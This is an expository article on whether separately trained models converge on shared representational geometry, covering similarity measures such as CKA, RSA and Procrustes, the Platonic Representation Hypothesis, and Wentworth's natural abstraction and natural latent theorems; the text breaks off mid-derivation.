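# When Representational Convergence Fails Across Dissimilar Training Distributions

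## What it means for two models to share a geometry

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained machine-learning models to arrange what they have learned in similar patterns. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models converge on one shared representation of reality as they become more capable. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed the related natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide range of learners will use roughly the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them.

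Such claims are most plausible for models trained on similar data. They are more interesting, but also more doubtful, when one model was trained on English and the other on Japanese, or one only on photographs and the other only on text. Testing the claims in these cases requires a definition of "similar pattern". Researchers use several definitions. Some are so strict that no two real models meet them, and at least one is so loose that any two models meet it on a small enough sample.

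### Embeddings and their arbitrary coordinates

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent an input such as a word, a text or an image. Each vector is a point in a space that usually has hundreds of dimensions, and the pattern of distances or similarities among a model's points is its representational geometry. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

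For words, the positions can come from text alone. This relies on the distributional hypothesis, which says that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, credits it to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2022), a set of lecture slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gives the example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which both appear near words like "eye" and "examined".

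Skip-gram, the best-known method of the word2vec family, turns the idea into a procedure. It gives every word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Going through the text, it nudges the vectors so that the dot product of a word and a neighbour (the sum of the products of their coordinates) rises for pairs that really occur together and falls for pairs put together at random. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed where this leads. The dot products approximate a table with one row per word and one column per neighbour, whose cells hold the pointwise mutual information,

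$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)},$$

shifted by a constant that is the same for every cell. If "oculist" and "eye" occur together eight times as often as chance would have it, their PMI is log 8, about 2.1. Word vectors are therefore a compressed record of which words keep company in one particular corpus, and a different corpus yields a different table.

The table does not fix the vectors, though. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, set out the problem for word2vec and for GloVe, another popular method. Write V for the matrix of word vectors and U for the matrix of context vectors. Only the product UV enters the training objective, and for any invertible matrix C

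$$(UC^{-1})(CV)=UV,$$

so CV fits the corpus exactly as well as V does. C may simply rotate the whole space. It may also stretch the space in one direction and squeeze it in another, and then the cosines between words change while the fit stays the same. In d dimensions there are d(d+1)/2 − 1 independent ways of doing this, which for vectors of 300 numbers makes 45,149.

In practice, a penalty on long vectors (in statistical terms, a suitable prior) reduces this freedom. It rules out stretching but still allows rotations and reflections, as *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) add in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that stretching affects neural network training but rotation does not, so a network that starts from random weights with no preferred direction is as likely to end up in one orientation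 as in another. The seventh number in one model's vector for "dog" therefore has nothing to do with the seventh number in another's, and the second model may not even have the same number of dimensions. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that interpretation should rest on structural relationships rather than coordinate values.

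### From equal distances to any linear map

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim of sameness is incomplete until it specifies which changes to a representation don't count as real differences. The more changes the claim allows, the weaker it is. The possible criteria, roughly from strictest to loosest, are equal distances, agreement after a rotation, agreement after any linear map, shared neighbours and shared broad categories.

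Two models have equal distances when every pair of items is exactly as far apart in one model as in the other. The two spaces are then isometric. Shifting, rotating or mirroring a space does not change its distances. Conversely, if all the distances agree, some combination of those movements maps one set of points exactly onto the other. Yao and colleagues regard isometry as generally unattainable for models that differ in width (the number of dimensions) and training objective.

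Agreement after a rotation is the workable version. Researchers centre both sets of points on their averages, often bring them to a common size, and look for the rotation or reflection that lays one set as nearly as possible on the other. This is Procrustes alignment, after the robber of Greek myth who made his guests fit the bed. Let X and Y hold two models' embeddings of the same n items, one item per row and in the same order. The Procrustes distance is

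$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F ,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Finding Q takes no trial and error. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits the matrix $X^\top Y$ into $A\Sigma B^\top$, in which A and B are rotations (or reflections) and Σ is a stretch, and the best Q is $AB^\top$. A distance of zero means a perfect fit.

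If Q may be any matrix W at all, the map can stretch and shear as well. Angles and distances no longer count, and what survives is coarser, such as which points lie on a common line or plane. The usual score, again on centred data, is the share of the variance in Y that a linear regression on X recovers:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_W\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}.$$

The claim that two models' embeddings match up to a linear map can be very weak. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are items in the comparison, any similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score to all representations of full rank, meaning those in which no item's vector is a linear combination of the others. For example, given 500 such vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, a linear map can send them to any 500 targets, including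 the embeddings of an unrelated model. Agreement after a linear map is therefore informative only if there are many more items than dimensions, or if the map also works on items not used to fit it.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice matters. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of identical design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they used several measures to pick the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Mean canonical correlation, a score that any invertible linear map leaves unchanged, was correct 1.4% of the time, and linear regression was correct 45.4% of the time. Centered kernel alignment, the measure they proposed, is unchanged only under rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. It was correct 99.3% of the time.

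### Comparing similarities and neighbours

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no map between the models. For each model it starts from a table of how similar every item is to every other, and it compares the two tables. Since a table has one row and one column per item, the models can differ in their number of dimensions. With centred data and dot products as the similarity, the comparison reduces to

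$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the numerator in terms of principal directions, the axes along which each cloud of points spreads most:

$$\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2 .$$

Here u lists the items' positions along a direction, scaled to length one, and λ is proportional to the variance along that direction. CKA therefore weights agreement between two directions by the product of their variances. If the main direction has ten times the variance of another in both models, agreement on it counts a hundred times as much. Two models that both separate animals from vehicles along their main direction can score high on CKA and still differ on nearly all finer distinctions.

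Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is older and comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate computational models to brain recordings, where it is hard to say which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording. Comparing tables of distances avoids the question. RSA lists the n(n−1)/2 distances between items in each model and correlates the two lists:

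$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_s\big(\operatorname{vec}(D^X),\operatorname{vec}(D^Y)\big).$$

D is a model's table of distances, "vec" lists the entries in its upper half, and ρₛ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Only the order of the distances matters, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out, so doubling the longest one doesn't change the score. This is the common form of RSA, though it can use other distances and correlations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty measures of representational similarity. The measures differ in which changes to a representation leave the score unchanged.

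CKA and RSA take in every pair of items, including pairs whose exact distance hardly matters. Huh and colleagues give the example of an orange and Bill Gates. Their first attempts with CKA had shown only a weak trend towards alignment, and they moved to a measure of local agreement, the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i one finds the k nearest neighbours in either model, counts the items that appear on both lists and divides by k. The score is the average over all items:

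$$m_k=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i\#(A_i\cap B_i),$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two lists of neighbours for item i, and # counts the items they have in common.

Their comparison of image models with language models used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set k, the number of nearest neighbors, to 10. A picture scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest pictures have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its own caption.

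Sharing nearest neighbours is a weaker requirement than agreement up to a linear map in one respect, since it ignores long distances, but neither implies the other. Two models can share neighbours with no linear map connecting them, and they can also agree perfectly up to a linear map but have different neighbours. For example, if three points are at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. Tripling all horizontal distances, which is a linear map, makes the third point the nearest.

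Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Back into Plato's Cave* that how fine a similarity the score can detect depends on the number of items compared. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest one per cent. In a collection this small, a photograph of a car may have almost any other car as a neighbour, and so may its caption. Among millions of items, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same car model in any pose. Both choices are sensible, but they differ. Such a pair of models shares broad categories, with cars near cars and birds near birds, but not the order within them, which is the loosest kind of sameness in the list. The overlap expected by chance, k/n, also shrinks, from about 0.01 at 1,024 items to 0.00001 at a million, which is one of several reasons to calibrate scores before comparing them across studies.

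### Finding the pairing without labels

All these formulas assume that row i of X and row i of Y represent the same item. This is easy to arrange for two image models, since both can process the same pictures. To compare image models with language models, Huh and colleagues paired each picture with its caption. For two languages, a dictionary supplies the pairs.

Finding the pairing when nobody supplies it is a different problem, and a harder one. The only clue is the pattern itself: an item should stand to its fellows in one space as its counterpart does in the other. If S^X and S^Y are the two tables of similarities, the task is to find the reordering π of the second set that maximises

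$$\sum_i\sum_j S^X_{ij}\,S^Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} .$$

This is the quadratic assignment problem. Ten items already allow 3,628,800 orderings, and no known method solves large cases both quickly and reliably.

Three items are enough to show what can go wrong even with a perfect solver. Take a triangle with AB = 1, BC = 2 and CA = 2.5, and a rotated copy whose corners are unlabeled. The corner where the sides of length 1 and 2.5 meet must be A, the corner between 1 and 2 must be B, and the last is C. The formula gives the same pairing. If we use distances instead of similarities and count each side once, the right pairing scores 1 + 4 + 6.25 = 11.25, and the other five score between 9 and 11. Procrustes alignment then gives the rotation.

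If the three sides are instead all 2, each of the six pairings scores 12. The copy is still perfect, and with known labels the Procrustes distance is zero. But the distances don't distinguish the corners, so a guess finds the right pairing one time in six. When the sides differ only slightly, recovering the pairing can depend on noise. Sides of 2, 2.01 and 2.02 determine a unique pairing, but if the second model reproduces each distance only to within 0.05, the sides may come out in a different order, and the best-scoring pairing will then be wrong.

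A failed match therefore does not prove that the geometries differ. Even a shared geometry may not allow the match to be recovered, and the search may also miss a pairing that exists. Dar (2025) ran into this search problem in *mini-vec2vec* when aligning pairs of text encoders (models that turn a sentence into an embedding) on two sets of sentences with no sentence in common. The method first groups the sentences on each side into clusters and matches the cluster centres by the formula above. A sentence's similarities to all the matched centres give its rough position, and each sentence on one side gets as its provisional partner the average of the sentences on the other side with the most similar positions. Procrustes alignment fits a rotation to these rough pairs, and many rounds of re-matching and re-fitting improve it. Dar found the matching of centres very sensitive, so a single unlucky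 run on the same embeddings could have looked like evidence against a shared geometry. The procedure therefore restarts the solver 30 times, keeps the best-scoring result, and repeats the whole clustering and matching several times to pool the outcomes. With these precautions it equals or beats vec2vec, an earlier method that needs far more computation.

A correct match does not prove that two geometries are equal. A triangle with sides 1.3, 2.2 and 3 pairs up correctly with one whose sides are 1, 2 and 2.5, although no two corresponding sides are equal. The geometries only need to be alike enough for the correct pairing to score better than any other.

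### Training data, fitting sample and test inputs

In a comparison of models, "different data" can mean three easily confused things. The training distribution is the source of a model's training data, including how often different items occur. The fitting sample is the data researchers use to fit a map between two trained models, such as the word pairs of a small dictionary or the two sets of sentences in Dar's method. The test inputs are the items on which researchers evaluate the map or compute a score like CKA.

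Kornblith and colleagues varied the training distribution and held the test inputs fixed. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, by computing CKA on each collection's test images in turn. CKA needs no map, so they needed no sample to fit one. The early layers were similar, but the later ones were not. The two training sets differ only mildly, since both contain small everyday photographs.

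Dar's experiment instead uses two sets of sentences that do not overlap but come from the same distribution. The lack of common sentences makes the pairing harder to find without making the subject matter on the two sides any different. Success under these conditions does not show what would happen if one side's sentences came from newspapers and the other's from medical records. How closely the encoders' own training data resembled each other is a separate question.

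The choice of test inputs can also mislead. Two models may arrange one set of inputs in the same way and another quite differently, so, as Yao and colleagues observe, a claim of convergence is always relative to the distribution used for the comparison. Huh and colleagues compared image and language models on a sample of captioned pictures from Wikipedia, whatever the models had trained on.

When word vectors fail to align, the cause is especially hard to identify because a word's embedding depends on the corpus it was learned from. Suppose a researcher trains English vectors on news and Hindi vectors on Wikipedia, fits a rotation on the 5,000 most frequent words, and tests it on rare ones. If the translations are poor, the cause may be the difference between the languages, the difference between news and encyclopedia text, or a rotation that works only for frequent words. The accuracy figure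 alone is not enough to tell which.

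## Two arguments that separate learners should converge

Embeddings depend on the training data, so it is not obvious why models trained on different data should end up with the same geometry. Huh and colleagues argue that some form of convergence should follow from the way neural networks learn and from the statistics of events. Wentworth argues that some form should follow from physics, because little information about any part of the world reaches the rest of it, which leaves learners few useful summaries to choose from.

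Huh and colleagues imagine a world of events, which they call Z. A camera turns the events into images, X, and people describe them in text, Y. A model that receives only X or only Y must still capture something of Z to model its data well. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine in *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that vision and language models align because they are "both shadows of the same world". He was alluding to Plato's cave, where prisoners know outside objects only by their shadows.

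The hypothesis goes beyond the observation that good models resemble each other. Two models trained on the same data might agree because both have learned the quirks of that dataset. Agreement between models trained on different data, or on different kinds of data, is better evidence that they have learned something about the world.

### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues name three pressures that should make networks' representations converge. One is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on the average brightness of a picture. If it must also name animals, judge distances and read signs, far fewer representations will work. Each additional task or training example rules some out.

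This shows that the range of possible representations narrows for each model, but not that two models narrow towards the same representation. They would do so only if their tasks depended on the same features of the world. Huh and colleagues accept that a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and that the argument covers only models that do well on many tasks.

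Greater model capacity also favors convergence. Suppose one representation is best for a given training objective. Small networks may be unable to express it and so learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. Networks with different objectives can also converge this way if those objectives have similar optima.

But the optimum also depends on the data. Huh and colleagues argue that with enough data, a model that does well on its training set also does well on the process that generates the data, which they equate with reality. They imagine a dataset of the entire internet and all offline scientific measurements. Two models trained on it would have the same target, but a model trained on English novels and one trained on satellite images don't obviously share a target, however large they are.

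Finally, two networks can give identical outputs on all their training data and still differ internally. Huh and colleagues appeal to a bias towards simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and Huh and colleagues propose that this bias is stronger in larger networks. The bias narrows the choice among representations that fit the same data. It helps less when the data differ, because the simplest fit to one dataset may not resemble the simplest fit to another.

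Huh and colleagues tested whether more competent vision models agree more with one another. They compared 78 models by their mutual nearest-neighbour scores on 1,000 photographs of places, and grouped them by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve. A model solved a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. The models that solved more tasks agreed more. But the collection ranges from an untrained network and small networks trained on artificial images to large networks trained on big photograph collections. The models differ in size, training data and competence, so the trend does not show which of these makes the strong models agree.

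### The original comparison of images and captions

The paper's best-known experiment compares Wikipedia pictures with their captions. It used five vision models and 11 language models, according to Quanta Magazine. Each layer of a network has its own embeddings, so Huh and colleagues scored every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest score. For the language models, they averaged the embeddings over the whole caption. The embedding of the last piece of text alone gave no strong signal.

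The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. But the score reached only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Chance would give about 0.01, or somewhat more when one keeps the best of many layer pairs, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a sign of major differences.

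CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, aligned better with the language models than the other vision models did. Its alignment fell after further training on image classification, which fits the idea that a narrow task allows more idiosyncratic representations. But CLIP had already learned from text, so its high score is only weak evidence that separate learners converge.

Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has advised three of the paper's four authors, objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design. Most data do not match so closely. An experiment by Huh and colleagues suggests that agreement depends on how much of the picture the text conveys. They had a language model condense detailed descriptions of pictures to various lengths, and the longer captions aligned better with the vision models.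 Koepke and colleagues have since used much larger collections, and a Swiss team re-examined the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

### From co-occurrence to a common geometry

The three pressures are reasons to expect models to converge, but they don't specify what the models would converge on. Huh and colleagues propose one candidate, which they derive for an idealised world.

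This world is a sequence of discrete events. One can observe an event as a picture, a sound or a word. Observation is deterministic and one-to-one, so each event has exactly one picture, and no two events have the same picture. Let P(a,b) be the probability that two observations from the same short stretch of time are a and b.

The learner is contrastive, which means that it learns by telling genuine pairs from random ones. A fraction p of its training pairs are genuine, with both observations from the same stretch of time. The members of the other pairs come from anywhere in the sequence. By Bayes' rule, the best possible estimate of the log-odds that a pair is genuine is

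$$\log\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)}=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The learner has to express its estimate as the dot product of two embeddings. If training succeeds perfectly, therefore,

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c,$$

where c is the same for every pair. With ten random pairs for each genuine one, c is log(1/10), or about −2.3. Skip-gram leads to nearly the same formula, as Levy and Goldberg found, except that it uses two vectors per word.

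The constant has no effect on distances. The squared distance between two embeddings is

$$f(a)\cdot f(a)+f(b)\cdot f(b)-2f(a)\cdot f(b),$$

and here c comes in twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. Two ideal learners with the same PMI table therefore have isometric spaces, which is the strictest kind of sameness.

Now let one learner observe the events as images and another as words. Each event has exactly one image and one word, so two images occur together exactly as often as the two events do, and the same goes for the two words. With z for events, x for images and y for words,

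$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b)-c_X=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=f_Y(y_a)\cdot f_Y(y_b)-c_Y .$$

This last step fails without one-to-one observation. Suppose the word "bank" covers two kinds of event, a visit to a lender and a walk along a river. Images distinguish the two. In text, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence between "bank" and "money" is an average of the ratios for the two kinds of event, weighted by how common each is. If lenders occur with money four times as often as expected by chance, and riversides half as often, the image learner has two PMI values, log 4 ≈ 1.39 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The word learner has a single value, which is 1.29 if nine in ten uses of "bank" refer to the lender and −0.16 if only one in ten does.

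The derivation also requires that embeddings with the right dot products exist. Not every table of numbers is a table of dot products, and an exact match may take about as many dimensions as there are events. Huh and colleagues prove that exact embeddings exist if the world is "smooth" enough. But their proof covers only worlds where no two different events occur together more often than by chance, and words like "oculist" and "eye" usually do. They present the condition as one example, and other conditions may be less restrictive.

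Huh and colleagues used colours as a check on real data. They counted how often pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs and computed the PMI. They also measured the distances between language models' embeddings of short sentences about 20 colour words. In both cases the colours fell into roughly the same arrangement as in a standard colour space modelled on human perception. The agreement between text and pixels is striking, but colour is a favourable case because it has a few basic dimensions and a common word for each region. Twenty words are also a small sample of a language.

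### "Bank", "money" and "river" in two corpora

Even with one-to-one observation, the derivation assumes that both learners draw on the same sequence of events, with the same frequencies, but real training sets differ in which events they cover and how often.

Suppose one corpus has 1,000 passages about finance and another has 1,000 about geography. Two words occur together when the same passage contains both. Suppose also that "bank" appears in 200 of the financial passages, "money" in 200 and "river" in 10, while in the geographical corpus the numbers are 100, 20 and 200. By chance, "bank" and "money" would occur together in 200 × 200 / 1,000 = 40 financial passages. If they actually occur together in 120, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.10. The table gives invented counts for all three pairs, each followed by the count expected by chance in brackets and then the PMI.

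| Pair | Financial corpus | Geographical corpus | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank, money | 120 (40): 1.10 | 1 (2): −0.69 | 121 (33): 1.30 |
| bank, river | 1 (2): −0.69 | 80 (20): 1.39 | 81 (31.5): 0.94 |
| money, river | 1 (2): −0.69 | 2 (4): −0.69 | 3 (23.1): −2.04 |

An ideal learner trained on the financial corpus represents "bank" as more similar to "money" than to "river", while one trained on the geographical corpus does the opposite. Adding a constant to all of a learner's similarities cannot change their order. A bigger model or longer training would not help either, since both learners already reproduce their data perfectly.

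The two meanings of "bank" explain much of the reversal, but combining the corpora can also change the PMI between unambiguous words. "Money" and "river" have a PMI of −0.69 in each corpus and −2.04 in the two combined. Most passages with "money" come from one corpus and most passages with "river" from the other, so in the combined collection the two words occur together far less often than expected from their overall frequencies.

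The argument is strongest for the combined corpus. Two learners that train on ever broader collections may end up with nearly the same mixture, and then they should arrive at nearly the same values. How close real models come to this is an empirical question. People write about what they find worth mentioning and photograph what they find worth looking at, so neither text nor photographs represent events in proportion to how often they happen. English and Japanese writers also differ in what they mention.

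Several critics have asked whether a table of co-occurrences should be called Platonic. *Reality and Practice*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the mathematics is purely relational and that the common geometry is a snapshot of changing human practice. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), representations cannot converge to the underlying statistical model of reality, because that model is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a more modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. The bank example favours this more modest reading, since both corpora come from the same world but lead to different geometries.

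Huh and colleagues concede that no text fully conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" as easily as the sentence does. They also acknowledge that their derivation strictly holds only for one-to-one observation. For other cases, they sketch a weaker hypothesis that two models align only up to a cap set by their capacity and by the information their inputs share. This hypothesis is more plausible but harder to refute, because unless someone measures the shared information independently, a low alignment score can always mean that the inputs had little in common.

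They also concede that some convergence may come from the AI community rather than from the world. Researchers often try to imitate human performance, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware.

If the stronger hypothesis is right, we should be able to find a map between two models without paired examples. Huh and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier attempts at unpaired translation between languages succeeded. The vec2vec method attempts to find such a map between text encoders.

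### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's argument starts from the world rather than from learners. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of his work, illustrates it with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The movement of each of the cat's hairs has no predictable effect on the mouse, because noise soon swamps such small effects. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and they would matter to almost anything else nearby, whatever its goals.

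Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts. The first, abstractability, is that for most systems the information relevant far away is low-dimensional, so a few numbers can summarize it. The second, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same summaries. The third, human compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, such as trees or cars.

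The case for abstractability rests on physical interactions being local. A detail can reach a distant place only through many intermediate steps, and most steps lose some of it. Chaos speeds up the loss by amplifying small uncertainties. Wentworth's telephone theorem makes part of this precise. In a chain of variables X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … where each depends on the past only through the one before, the information about X₀ can never increase and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever information survives in the long run must therefore pass from link to link almost without loss. Chan, Lang and Jenner worked out a formal proof.

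The theorem does not involve learners, and it doesn't guarantee that what survives is simple. To address these points, Chan, Lang and Jenner break the hypothesis into smaller claims. They separate the universality hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, from the redundant information hypothesis, a proposal for describing those abstractions mathematically. One could accept the first and reject the second.

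Universality has four parts. The first is that most cognitive systems draw their abstractions from the same small pool of information. Different observers of a rotating gear may track its speed, mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. Exactly which systems count is unsettled. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth's working answer is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

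The next claim is that the abstractions in use form a roughly discrete set. Small overlap in the underlying information would not be enough for this. Someone could track the gear's speed of rotation ω and its temperature T, but one could just as well track a mixture such as

$$\omega^{\alpha}\,T^{\beta}$$

for any numbers α and β. Varying the exponents smoothly gives endless concepts, each a little different from the next. If learners could stop anywhere on this continuum, two of them might have similar concepts that never quite matched. Discreteness means that they settle on speed and temperature and leave the mixtures alone. A rough match is then enough to identify a concept, much as a blurred letter is still readable because the alphabet has so few letters. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow for some ambiguity around each abstraction, as long as neighbouring ones do not run into each other.

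The two remaining claims are that general-purpose systems can learn all the same abstractions, and that both humans and machine-learning models use them. Because the first claim is about what systems can learn, a model that lacks a concept only because its training data didn't require it is compatible with the hypothesis. Similarly, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but needs only a few examples to acquire one. A stronger counterexample would be a capable model that had ample relevant data and still divided the subject into different concepts.

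As evidence, Chan, Lang and Jenner mention that people often learn a new concept from one or a few examples, and that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, developed some human chess concepts. They call the broader evidence from neural networks mixed, and are more sceptical than Wentworth about how much the theory has established.

The redundant information hypothesis holds that natural abstractions depend only on information that many parts of a system carry. For example, a gear's speed of rotation is redundant because it can be estimated from any small patch of the gear, whereas the velocity of a single atom cannot be estimated from distant patches. Redundancy does not explain why abstractions are discrete, though, because speed and temperature are both redundant and so is every mixture of the two.

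### Natural latents and the translation theorem

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a theorem, based on redundancy, about when one learner's concepts can be expressed in another's. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model infers or posits rather than observes. Two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but Alice explains them with her latent Λ^A and Bob with his latent Λ^B.

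A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ be independent once the latent is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires that each observable by itself determine the latent:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. You get almost the same estimate of the temperature from either chunk, and once you know the temperature, learning the details of one chunk gives you practically no more information about the other.

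The theorem has two assumptions. The first, which Wentworth and Lorell call "Agreement on Observables", is that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid M^A)=P(X_1,X_2\mid M^B),$$

where M^A and M^B are the two models. The other is that both latents satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he has chosen, if and only if hers is natural.

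Naturalness is sufficient because Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's latent can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. Naturalness is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂, and these two conditions together are redundancy. If Bob's latent is natural as well, each latent is a function of the other, and the two contain exactly the same information.

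Real cases meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a person flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, unless the coin is almost fair. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

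Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that quantity. The proven error bounds also get worse as the number of observables grows, which is why Wentworth and Lorell prefer to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

A latent may also contain randomness of its own that no observation determines. An earlier version of *Natural Latents* used such stochastic latents and obtained less satisfying guarantees, according to Wentworth and Lorell's accompanying post. They had argued in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, at least approximately, a deterministic one does too. The first proof contained an error they could not repair, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

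For models with dissimilar training data, Agreement on Observables is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A perfect learner reproduces the probabilities in its training distribution, so two perfect learners with different distributions will generally disagree about the observables. Suppose Alice has only seen gas at equilibrium, while Bob has often seen containers heated at one end. Alice can infer the temperature of one half of a container from the temperature of the other half. Bob can't do this reliably, so a single temperature for the whole container, which is natural in Alice's model, fails redundancy in his. He may still use temperature as a concept for smaller regions that are each close to equilibrium. The theorem does not cover Alice and Bob's disagreement about how the two halves are related, but it may well apply within each region.

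The assumption covers only X₁ and X₂, which need not be everything that Alice and Bob observe. They can disagree about the rest of the world and still have a guarantee for the part where their predictions coincide. For text models, that part takes some work to specify. An English model and a Japanese model predict different sentences, so they have no observables in common until someone specifies what in the world both kinds of sentence are about.

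### Shared similarities and shared concepts

Huh and colleagues predict that models will represent the same similarities among items, while Wentworth predicts that they will have the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell count Huh and colleagues' results among the signs that concepts converge in practice, but neither prediction implies the other.

Suppose one model stores temperature as T and another stores it as 1/T. Each can compute the other's value exactly, so by the theorem's standard they have the same latent. Their nearest neighbours can still differ. Given objects at 10, 20 and 40 kelvin, the first model places the 20 K object closer to the 10 K one, while the second, which stores 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, places it closer to the 40 K one.

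Similarities can also match without any discrete concepts behind them. The PMI derivation still holds in a world whose events vary smoothly and form no natural groups. Two ideal learners in that world would reproduce the same table of co-occurrences, but human categories such as "tree" or "car" might not correspond to anything in particular in either learner.

The two hypotheses therefore need different tests. If the distances among English word vectors differ from those among their Japanese counterparts, that is direct evidence against a common geometry. Evidence against common concepts would have to show that one model lacks information about a concept, or that it divides the subject differently even though its data gave it every opportunity to learn the usual division.

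## Views that only part of the structure is shared

In the idealised cases above, two learners end up with the same distances or the same latents. Researchers who have measured real models offer two weaker accounts. The first is that models come to share part of their geometry, such as which items are neighbours, and differ in the rest. The second is that their agreement comes from overlapping training data, similar architectures, or measures that give high scores even to unrelated models. Both accounts may be partly right.

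### How width and depth inflate similarity scores

Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA and related measures rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common.

One reason is width. CKA compares two tables of similarities among n items. Suppose both sets of embeddings consist of independent random numbers. In a few dimensions some items happen to be similar, and each table has its own accidental pattern. In thousands of dimensions these accidents average out. Every item is then similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to all others, so the two tables look the same and CKA approaches 1. For two unrelated models with d dimensions each, the expected score is roughly

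$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

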